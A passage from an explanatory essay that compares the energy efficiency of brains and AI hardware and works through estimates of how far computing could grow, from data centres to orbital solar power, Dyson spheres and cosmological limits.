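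Like a chip, the cortex uses most of its energy for communication. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the cortex's energy use between computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs and reaches the point of firing, and communication, which covers sending spikes along axons and releasing chemicals at synapses. Computation took 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts. The rest of the brain's 20 watts goes to its other parts, to keeping cells alive, and to heat lost in turning glucose into ATP. They calculated that a neuron's computation is about 10⁸ times less efficient than physics allows.

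This ratio is close to the 40 to 55 in the earlier example of a language model serving a single user. But the brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it, so only the spikes have to travel. An ordinary AI chip also has to move the connection strengths, which number in the thousands for every neuron.

### Whether the brain is near a practical limit

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argued that the brain is close to the best that any conventional machine could do with the same speed and materials. Cannell estimated the least energy that the brain's wiring and synapses could use, then compared the total with what the brain actually uses.

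Cannell estimated the energy used by wiring by treating every wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron in a circuit. He assumed that each segment needs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules to pass on a bit reliably. This gives 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, similar to the wires on real chips. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre. If each fibre carries 10 bits per second, the wiring needs about 1 watt.

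Cannell assumed that synapses multiply analog signals at up to 8 bits of precision. By the earlier rule for analog signals, 8 bits require about 4⁸, or 66,000, moving charges. At the brain's low voltages, each operation then uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second use 0.1 to 1 watt. The combined estimate for wiring and synapses is within about an order of magnitude of the 10 watts that Cannell attributed to the brain's computing.

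The same reasoning would explain why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second. Cannell calculated that the same circuits running at a megahertz would use about 10 kilowatts, and at a gigahertz about 10 megawatts, far too much heat to remove from something the size of a head. On this view, computers that match the brain will be near the limits of ordinary hardware, which leaves less room for rapid improvement afterwards.

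These claims led to a prize contest that attracted more than 100 technical comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning replies, most of which disputed the wiring estimate. Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, argued that the Landauer bound doesn't apply to each segment of a wire because the segments aren't separate memories. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring segments therefore never hold different bits, so nothing merges two states into one.

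Another winner, writing as spxtr, offered a counterexample. A 100-metre length of a commercial coaxial cable loses 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. By Shannon's formula, the 0.094 watts that arrive could carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, well below the 10 fJ that Cannell had given as the minimum even at low voltage. This rules out Cannell's figure as a universal minimum for wires, but the cable is about an inch thick, so it doesn't prove that nanometre-scale wires could do as well.

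Cannell replied that the segment model gives a capacitance of 130 picofarads per metre, close to the value for real wires, and that this match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. But switching energy also depends on voltage, and at 0.1 V the one-millimetre chip wire in the earlier example would lose only 1 fJ per switch, a tenth of Cannell's minimum. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and concluded that the segment model "seems likely invalid".

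The synapse estimate is sounder, because analog precision does take energy, but it depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. Direct measurements put the average synapse nearer 5 bits, which would need only 1/64 as many charges. Cannell responds that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so an estimate based on average precision would be too low.

Part of the dispute was about which limit to use. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies to Cannell's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from thermodynamic limits. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the table above puts the brain 6.8 orders of magnitude from the Landauer bound. Cannell's gap is much smaller because his limit includes the energy needed for reliability, analog precision and wires that dissipate their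 signals. Reversible computing could avoid much of this energy use, and Cannell later accepted that his claim should cover only conventional computation.

Computers also don't need to match the brain's energy use to be useful. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Even if the brain uses close to the least practical energy for each operation, some other method might do the same thinking with far fewer operations.

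### Energy per word

Brains and computers can be compared by the energy they use for the same task, without counting the brain's operations. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy per word.

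The result depends on how many people share the chip. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, a model serving 56 users uses an estimated 0.44 joules per word, but a model serving one user uses about 8 joules, slightly more than the brain. A brain can't divide its synapses' energy use among 56 conversations. It also has more memory. At 4.7 bits per synapse, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that it can store 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of the largest of the 170 AI chips.

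The 6 joules also power sight, balance, breathing and everything else the brain does while a person talks. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a brain at rest. That extra 5%, about one watt, comes to 0.3 joules per word, which is about what the shared model uses. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full amount because a brain can't switch the rest off.

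### A lifetime of learning

Like a training run, a brain's learning can be measured in total FLOP and energy. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 5.6 megawatt-hours, in that time. Estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the total is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, but the energy use stays the same.

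xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million.

| | Brain, 32 years | Grok 4, final training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
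| Energy per operation | 20 fJ | 2.2 pJ | 110 |
| Total energy | 5.6 MWh | 310 GWh | 56,000 |

The total of 56,000 is fairly reliable, but its split between the number of operations and the energy per operation depends on how many operations the brain performs per second, which is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10¹⁷, Grok 4 used only 5 times as many operations as a lifetime of learning but 11,000 times as much energy for each. If the brain performs 10¹³, nearly all the difference is in the number of operations. Better hardware and better software could each close part of the gap, but how much each could contribute depends on the same uncertain figure.

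Comparing only the brain with a final training run leaves out energy on both sides. A person needs a body to learn, and Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's roughly 100 watts, which comes to 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years, about the energy needed to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. Evolution also took an enormous amount of trial and error to produce the brain's design.

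### Forethought's thirteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues used the lifetime figure to estimate how much better AI software could become. They measured the gain in effective compute, meaning that software which needs ten times fewer operations for the same result counts as one order of magnitude. Their estimate has four steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. GPT-6, a future model when they wrote in early 2025, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, if the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
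3. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.
4. The brain isn't the limit either. Better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The second step relied on a pattern that had already begun to break down. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its main training phase to continue this pattern, which OpenAI abandoned. Epoch AI's figures show that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would rise from Grok 4's level to 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2028.

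The next table replaces the assumed GPT-6 with Grok 4 and varies the brain's operation count. All the gaps are in orders of magnitude.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Lifetime FLOP | Gap to 10²⁹ FLOP | Gap to Grok 4 | Grok 4 gap plus 4–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 | 4.7 | 8.7–16.7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 | 2.7 | 6.7–14.7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 0.7 | 4.7–12.7 |

Using Carlsmith's central figure lowers the midpoint from 13 to about 11. The method also gives a larger headroom whenever a company trains a larger model, even if the software stays the same. That would be reasonable only if the larger model had roughly human ability. But current models outperform most people at some tasks and do worse at others, so no training run clearly corresponds to human ability.

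A language model also learns far more facts than any person. Someone who heard 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about 2.2 billion words in 32 years, or 4.4 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 3,500 times as many. The model used 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, while the brain in this example used 2.3 × 10¹⁴ for each token it heard. The model therefore used about 90 times less computation per token, though the brain was also learning to see, move and deal with other people. The model's total computation was larger only because it trained on so much more text. Some of that text gave it knowledge of thousands of subjects and dozens of languages, and a fair comparison would count this knowledge as extra output instead of waste.

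Evolution complicates the comparison in the other direction, because a baby's brain isn't a blank network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store at most 0.8 gigabytes. That is at least 70,000 times too little to specify every synapse, but enough to encode the brain's layout, its rules for learning and what it finds rewarding. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even a trillionth of that would be 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of the assumed GPT-6 run. Software could match a person's learning efficiency only if developers found an equally good starting point. But their search could be much more efficient than evolution's, and they would need to succeed only once, because every later model could start from the result.

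The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. Davidson and colleagues take them from work by Davidson that was unpublished at the time, and give general reasons for them: people spend little of their lives on focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, the brain has far more synapses than its experience can train well, and evolution had to work within the limits of biology. Only the first reason is easy to quantify. Twenty thousand hours of schooling and study is about 7% of a billion seconds, so removing everything else would save a factor of 14, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. That assumes the other 93% contributes nothing, which is doubtful because people rely partly on what they have seen and done to understand what they read. No comparable calculation supports the remaining 3 to 11 orders of magnitude.

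A gain of several orders of magnitude is plausible, because people differ greatly in how quickly they learn and nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible algorithm. But 13 is the midpoint of a very wide guessed range and should be trusted less than a physical limit.

### Measured progress in software and cost

Better software has already reduced the computation needed to train neural networks. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and other researchers, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a reduction of 2.7 orders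 of magnitude would take 6 years, and one of 13 orders would take 29.

Some of that progress may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 and tried to account for it by removing individual improvements from small models. The improvements they tested, plus others in the literature, explained a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. A small model trained today would therefore show much less progress than a large one. The room left for software improvement also varies with model size.

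The cost of a given result has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Three separate effects contribute:

- Better hardware uses less energy per operation. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts this gain at about 40% a year.
- Better software needs fewer operations per answer, for example because a small model trained on a larger one's output can replace it.
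- Prices per operation fall when chips become cheaper, when operators keep them busier or when sellers accept lower profits. This saves the buyer money without necessarily saving energy.

More efficient hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 13-fold yearly fall, or about an eighth of it on a logarithmic scale. Software and price together account for the remaining factor of about 9. The 8-month halving time for language models is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, but it can't simply be divided out as well, because it applies to computation used in training, not in answering questions.

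An example from Epoch AI allows a rough comparison between AI and the brain. In January 2025, an AI model that could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a model with the same score cost 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold drop. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 14,000 joules of electricity, which a brain uses in about 12 minutes. Each answer used less than that unless the seller was losing money.

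## The Sun's output as an energy budget for computing

Better chips and software get more computing out of each joule, but computing can also grow by using more joules. The usual yardstick for how far that growth could go is the Sun, which emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), draws about 4.2 × 10⁷ watts. The Sun's output is about 9 × 10¹⁸ times larger.

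This gap is a ratio of two amounts of power and has no bearing on efficiency. KAIROS, which leads the Green500, draws 46 kilowatts, 22 orders of magnitude less than the Sun's output. Its gap is wider than LineShine's because it draws less power, yet it does 40% more arithmetic per joule. All the Sun's light could power 9 × 10¹⁸ copies of LineShine without making any of them more efficient.

### From one machine to the Sun

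| | Power, watts | Orders of magnitude below the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 4.2 × 10⁷ | 19.0 |
| xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | 3 × 10⁸ | 18.1 |
| Planned campus of 400,000 Nvidia GB200 processors | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 17.5 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 15.8 |
| World electricity | 3.5 × 10¹² | 14.0 |
| World primary energy, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 13.3 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9.3 |
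| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 0 |

Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion to electricity. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives the figures for primary energy, all data centres and the planned campus. Colossus was the largest AI supercomputer in early 2025. If the growth of earlier years continued, the largest site at the end of 2026 would draw about 1 gigawatt, close to the planned campus's draw and 17.5 orders of magnitude below the Sun's output.

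In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that ranks imagined civilisations by the power they use. In Carl Sagan's later version, a Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts and a Type II civilisation uses 10²⁶, roughly the output of a star. The Earth receives 17 times Sagan's Type I figure in sunlight, although writers often describe Type I as the sunlight that falls on a planet. Kardashev set Type I at 4 × 10¹² watts, the power humanity was then using, so by his definition humanity has already passed it.

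Gurses adds a second index to this scale, for energy per operation, which separates growth in power from growth in efficiency. From ENIAC in the 1940s to the El Capitan supercomputer, the rate of operations rose by 14.8 orders of magnitude, of which 2.1 came from more power and 12.7 from better efficiency.

AI supercomputers, by contrast, have grown mostly by using more power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the power use of the leading systems doubled each year between 2019 and 2025, while their efficiency rose by only 34% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the added power accounts for about 70% of their growth in performance.

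### How long the growth could last

Pilz and colleagues gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. They give the doubling time for power as a year in some parts of the paper and 13 months in others. Their projection of 9 gigawatts for the leading machine in June 2030 fits 13 months better. The leading machine's power grew more slowly than the trend, from 13 megawatts in January 2019 to 300 in March 2025, doubling every 16 months.

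Growing by nineteen orders of magnitude takes 63 doublings, or 68 years at 13 months each. If the power use of a 1.2-gigawatt campus doubled every 13 months, it would match the world's present electricity supply after 12 years, the world's primary energy use after 15 years, all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 29 years, and the Sun's entire output after 63 years.

The trend will break long before then. The world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and the International Energy Agency projects 945 for 2030, according to Sharma, which means growth of about 15% a year, or a doubling every five years. If both trends continued, a single site would use as much power as all the world's data centres by about 2035. At 15% a year, data centres would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 110 years. The astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues also put that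 point about a century away, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021).

Money is another obstacle. Colossus cost about $7 billion for 300 megawatts, and the projected 9-gigawatt machine would cost $200 billion, or about $22 per watt in both cases. At that price, enough hardware to use all the world's electricity would cost nearly $80 trillion, about two thirds of the world's annual economic output. Much of it would need replacing every few years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI development, assumes that computing hardware loses 30% of its value a year and that the cost of expansion rises faster than the amount added, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

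Pilz and colleagues expect power to become a serious constraint before chips or money do. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could spread a training run over several sites, which would reduce the power each grid connection has to supply but not the total.

### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and so does most of the energy used for anything else. Humanity uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. By the usual estimate of climate sensitivity, each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C, so this heat accounts for about 0.03 °C of warming, far less than greenhouse gases do.

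Heat from energy use would warm the Earth noticeably at around 10¹⁴ watts, five times present use, which would add about 0.16 °C. At 10¹⁵ watts it would add about 1.6 °C. Gurses calculates that at 10¹⁶ watts, Sagan's Type I, the Earth would have to radiate at about 260 K to get rid of the heat. That is 5 °C above its present radiating temperature, and feedbacks such as melting ice would make the surface warming larger.

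*GATE* sets such a ceiling by allowing computing to use 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. At the estimated CMOS limit for 4-bit arithmetic, this gives 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. The 1% allowance is generous, since it amounts to 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

The heat matters less if the power comes from solar panels on the ground, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission, fusion and power beamed down from space all add their full amount of heat.

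### Energy budgets as operations

Multiplying each power budget by an efficiency gives a rate of computing. The table uses three efficiencies: Sharma's round figure for current AI hardware in real use, the estimated CMOS limit at 16 bits, and the Landauer bound at 300 K with ten erased bits per 8-bit operation.

| Power budget | Present hardware, 10¹² FLOP/J | CMOS limit, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J | Landauer bound, 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J |
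|---|---|---|---|
| World primary energy | 1.9 × 10²⁵ per second | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.6 × 10³² |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 4.9 × 10³¹ | 5.9 × 10³⁶ |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ |

The middle figure in the first row corresponds to the 10³⁵ operations a year that Ho and colleagues calculated from slightly older energy data. They counted all primary energy as if it were electricity. Present power stations use an average of 2.3 units of primary energy to deliver one unit of electricity, so the realistic total is nearer 6 × 10³⁴ operations a year.

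Sharma estimates that the world's machine-learning hardware performed between 2 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ operations per second in 2024. The world's whole energy supply could support roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times as much on the same kind of hardware. Sharma concludes that the limit on machine computing is how people choose to allocate energy. Power could still be the tightest constraint on AI companies, because the energy already has other users, and a company that wants gigawatts at one place within two years must build power stations and lines to get them.

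At the Landauer bound, the Sun's output would power 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second at 300 K. A machine that came close to this rate would also need a way to get rid of the heat.

### Data centres in orbit

A computer in space can cool itself only by radiating, because no air or water carries its heat away. A perfect radiator at 300 K gives off 459 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating a gigawatt therefore takes at least 1.1 square kilometres of flat radiator with both sides facing empty space. The solar panels need a larger area. At 20% efficiency they produce about 270 watts per square metre, so supplying a gigawatt takes 3.7 square kilometres.

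Humanity had roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels in Earth orbit in 2023 (Wright, 2023, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*). In full sunlight they would produce about 27 megawatts, which is not enough to run LineShine.

Several companies want to run large amounts of computing in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. The same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which is to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts annually. That is nearly twice the average power all data centres used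 in 2025, but more than 15 orders of magnitude below the Sun's output.

Computing in space is attractive because a solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost never in shadow. Google estimates that it could produce up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on the ground. The computers' heat would also go straight to space without warming the Earth.

Whether these plans make sense depends on weight. SpaceX's figure allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt. A kilowatt needs nearly 5 square metres of panel and radiator, so the panels and radiators could weigh at most about 2 kilograms per square metre, even if the chips weighed nothing. At $1,500 per kilogram, about the lowest launch price in 2025, launching 10 kilograms per kilowatt costs $15 per watt, compared with about $4.40 per watt for five years of electricity on Earth at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Google's plan assumes that launch prices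 will fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the launch cost to $2 per watt. The satellites would cost extra and would be hard to repair.

### Computing around a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture all its light, now known as a Dyson sphere. Since it cannot store a star's output for long, it must radiate as much power as it absorbs. A sphere of radius R at temperature T radiates

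P = 4πR²σT⁴

from its outer surface, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For the Sun's output at 300 K, the radius is 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At one kilogram per square metre, the sphere would weigh 8 × 10²³ kilograms, more than Mars.

A colder sphere erases more bits per joule, but it has to be much larger. Wright worked out the greatest rate of erasure for a sphere around a star:

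rate = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_star)

Here L is the star's power and T_star its surface temperature, 5,772 K for the Sun. The last factor accounts for the entropy that sunlight carries in, which the sphere must also dispose of. The factor of 4/3 appears because a joule of thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than a joule of heat flowing into a large bath at the same temperature. At 300 K, the result is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, slightly more than the simple estimate.

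| Temperature | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Area compared with 300 K | Erasures per second | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.008 | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 81 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 170 | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days |
| 10 K | 1,500 | 810,000 | 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 18 days |

Lowering the operating temperature from 300 K to 10 K increases the computing rate by a factor of about 30 but takes 810,000 times as much material. The rate grows only with the fourth root of the radiating area, so doubling the material adds about 20%. Radiation left over from the Big Bang also limits how low the temperature can go, because it keeps the sky at 2.7 K. Radiating away the Sun's output at 3 K would take a sphere about half a light-year in radius.

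Wright therefore expects builders to prefer small, hot spheres. A builder with only enough material for a few satellites would do best to place them as close to the star as they could survive, because the stronger light there outweighs the better efficiency further out. Wright also found that these conclusions hardly depend on the engines' efficiency. With a more practical heat engine, the 300 K sphere would lose about a fifth of its computing rate.

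One popular design, the Matrioshka brain, surrounds the star with nested shells, each powered by the waste heat of the shell inside it. Robert Bradbury, who proposed it, estimated that it could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Wright showed that nesting does not increase the amount of computation possible at the Landauer bound. The number of erasures depends on how much entropy the light gains between the star and the outermost shell, and an inner shell only performs some of those erasures closer to the star. With imperfect engines, inner shells reduce the total number of erasures.

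The result reverses for computers that work far above the bound and use the same energy per operation at any temperature, as present chips roughly do. Each shell can then reuse the previous one's waste heat. Five ideal shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, though the outermost would need most of the material.

Laughlin, Adams and colleagues proposed using dying stars instead. Such a star swells and blows off carbon-rich dust, which could serve as raw material for tiny computers drifting outwards in the star's wind. Centauri Dreams gives a maximum of 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations per second for one such star, about 2,000 times the Sun's figure at 300 K, mainly because these stars are so bright. The cloud of computers would be 220 times as large as the Earth's orbit and run at 150 to 200 K. Its builders would have to replace it every 300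 years or so, and this phase of the star's life would last only about 10,000 years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Since the Landauer bound falls with temperature, a civilisation might get more computing from its energy by saving it until the universe is colder. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that aliens may have gathered their resources and gone dormant for this reason, which would explain why nobody has seen signs of them.

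The background radiation cools as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that after about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below the temperature of a faint, permanent radiation produced by the accelerating expansion, 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A computer could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits per joule as it could at today's background temperature. Waiting longer would not increase this number, because the temperature stops falling.

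Much of this gain may be unattainable. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, which the background will reach in 270 billion years, bits flip mainly by quantum tunnelling, and further cooling no longer makes them more reliable. Waiting only until then would give a gain of about 3 × 10⁸. A reversible computer would also gain much less from waiting, because it erases few bits. Sandberg and colleagues reply that even such a machine must prepare blank memory and correct errors.

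Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel raised a more basic objection in 2019, in *Comment on "The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox"*. They argue that the calculation assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and could absorb entropy directly. For example, a computer can swap an unwanted random bit for a zero from a memory known to contain only zeros, without releasing kT ln 2 of heat. Each bit of entropy that such matter can absorb allows one erasure, whatever the date, so waiting doesn't increase the number of erasures it allows.

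Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned such stores but thought that creating one would take work unless nature supplied it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that nature supplies enormous ones. Their objection seems to refute the claim that a civilisation has to wait to use its resources well. Low temperatures would still help a civilisation that had used up these stores and had only energy left.

Waiting for the universe to cool would make almost no difference to a computer powered by the Sun. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, during which the cosmic microwave background will cool only from 2.7 K to about 2 K. However cold the sky is, a Dyson sphere's radiators will stay at 300 K unless someone makes them larger.

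### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and colleagues included energy in their estimate of how far AI could progress. They treat the production of chips as limited by the power available to run them, and calculate the possible growth in three steps:

1. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. This share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together with the first step this gives a factor of 300,000, which they round down to 5 orders of magnitude.
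3. Solar power in space could add another factor of a billion, or 9 orders.

The second step, a 3,000-fold increase, looks too high. Sunlight reaching the Earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, which panels with 20% efficiency would convert to 37 watts of electricity. Even if the baseline is only the present electricity supply, a 3,000-fold increase would require covering more than half the planet with panels. Covering a tenth of the land would provide about 160 times the present supply. Using that figure lowers the Earth-based total from 5.5 orders of magnitude, before rounding, to about 4.2.

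The total including space looks too low, if anything. By this estimate, AI chips were using about 7 gigawatts, which is 16.7 orders of magnitude below the Sun's output, while the three steps give a difference of 14. Part of the gap comes from leaving most of the energy for other uses. The rest comes from rounding and from applying AI's share of electricity to energy of all kinds.

Davidson and colleagues add 13 orders of magnitude for software and 6 for chip technology to the gain from energy, reaching a total of 24 using energy captured on Earth and about 33 using the Sun's output. The orders of magnitude can be added because effective compute is the product of the energy used, the operations per joule and the usefulness of each operation. But the estimate for software alone spans 8 orders of magnitude.

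The energy and chip figures also depend on each other. The 6 orders of magnitude for chips are based on heat leaving at about 300 K. Radiating the Sun's whole output at that temperature requires the sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. A sphere at 1,000 K would need less than a hundredth of the area, but computing would be half an order of magnitude less efficient.
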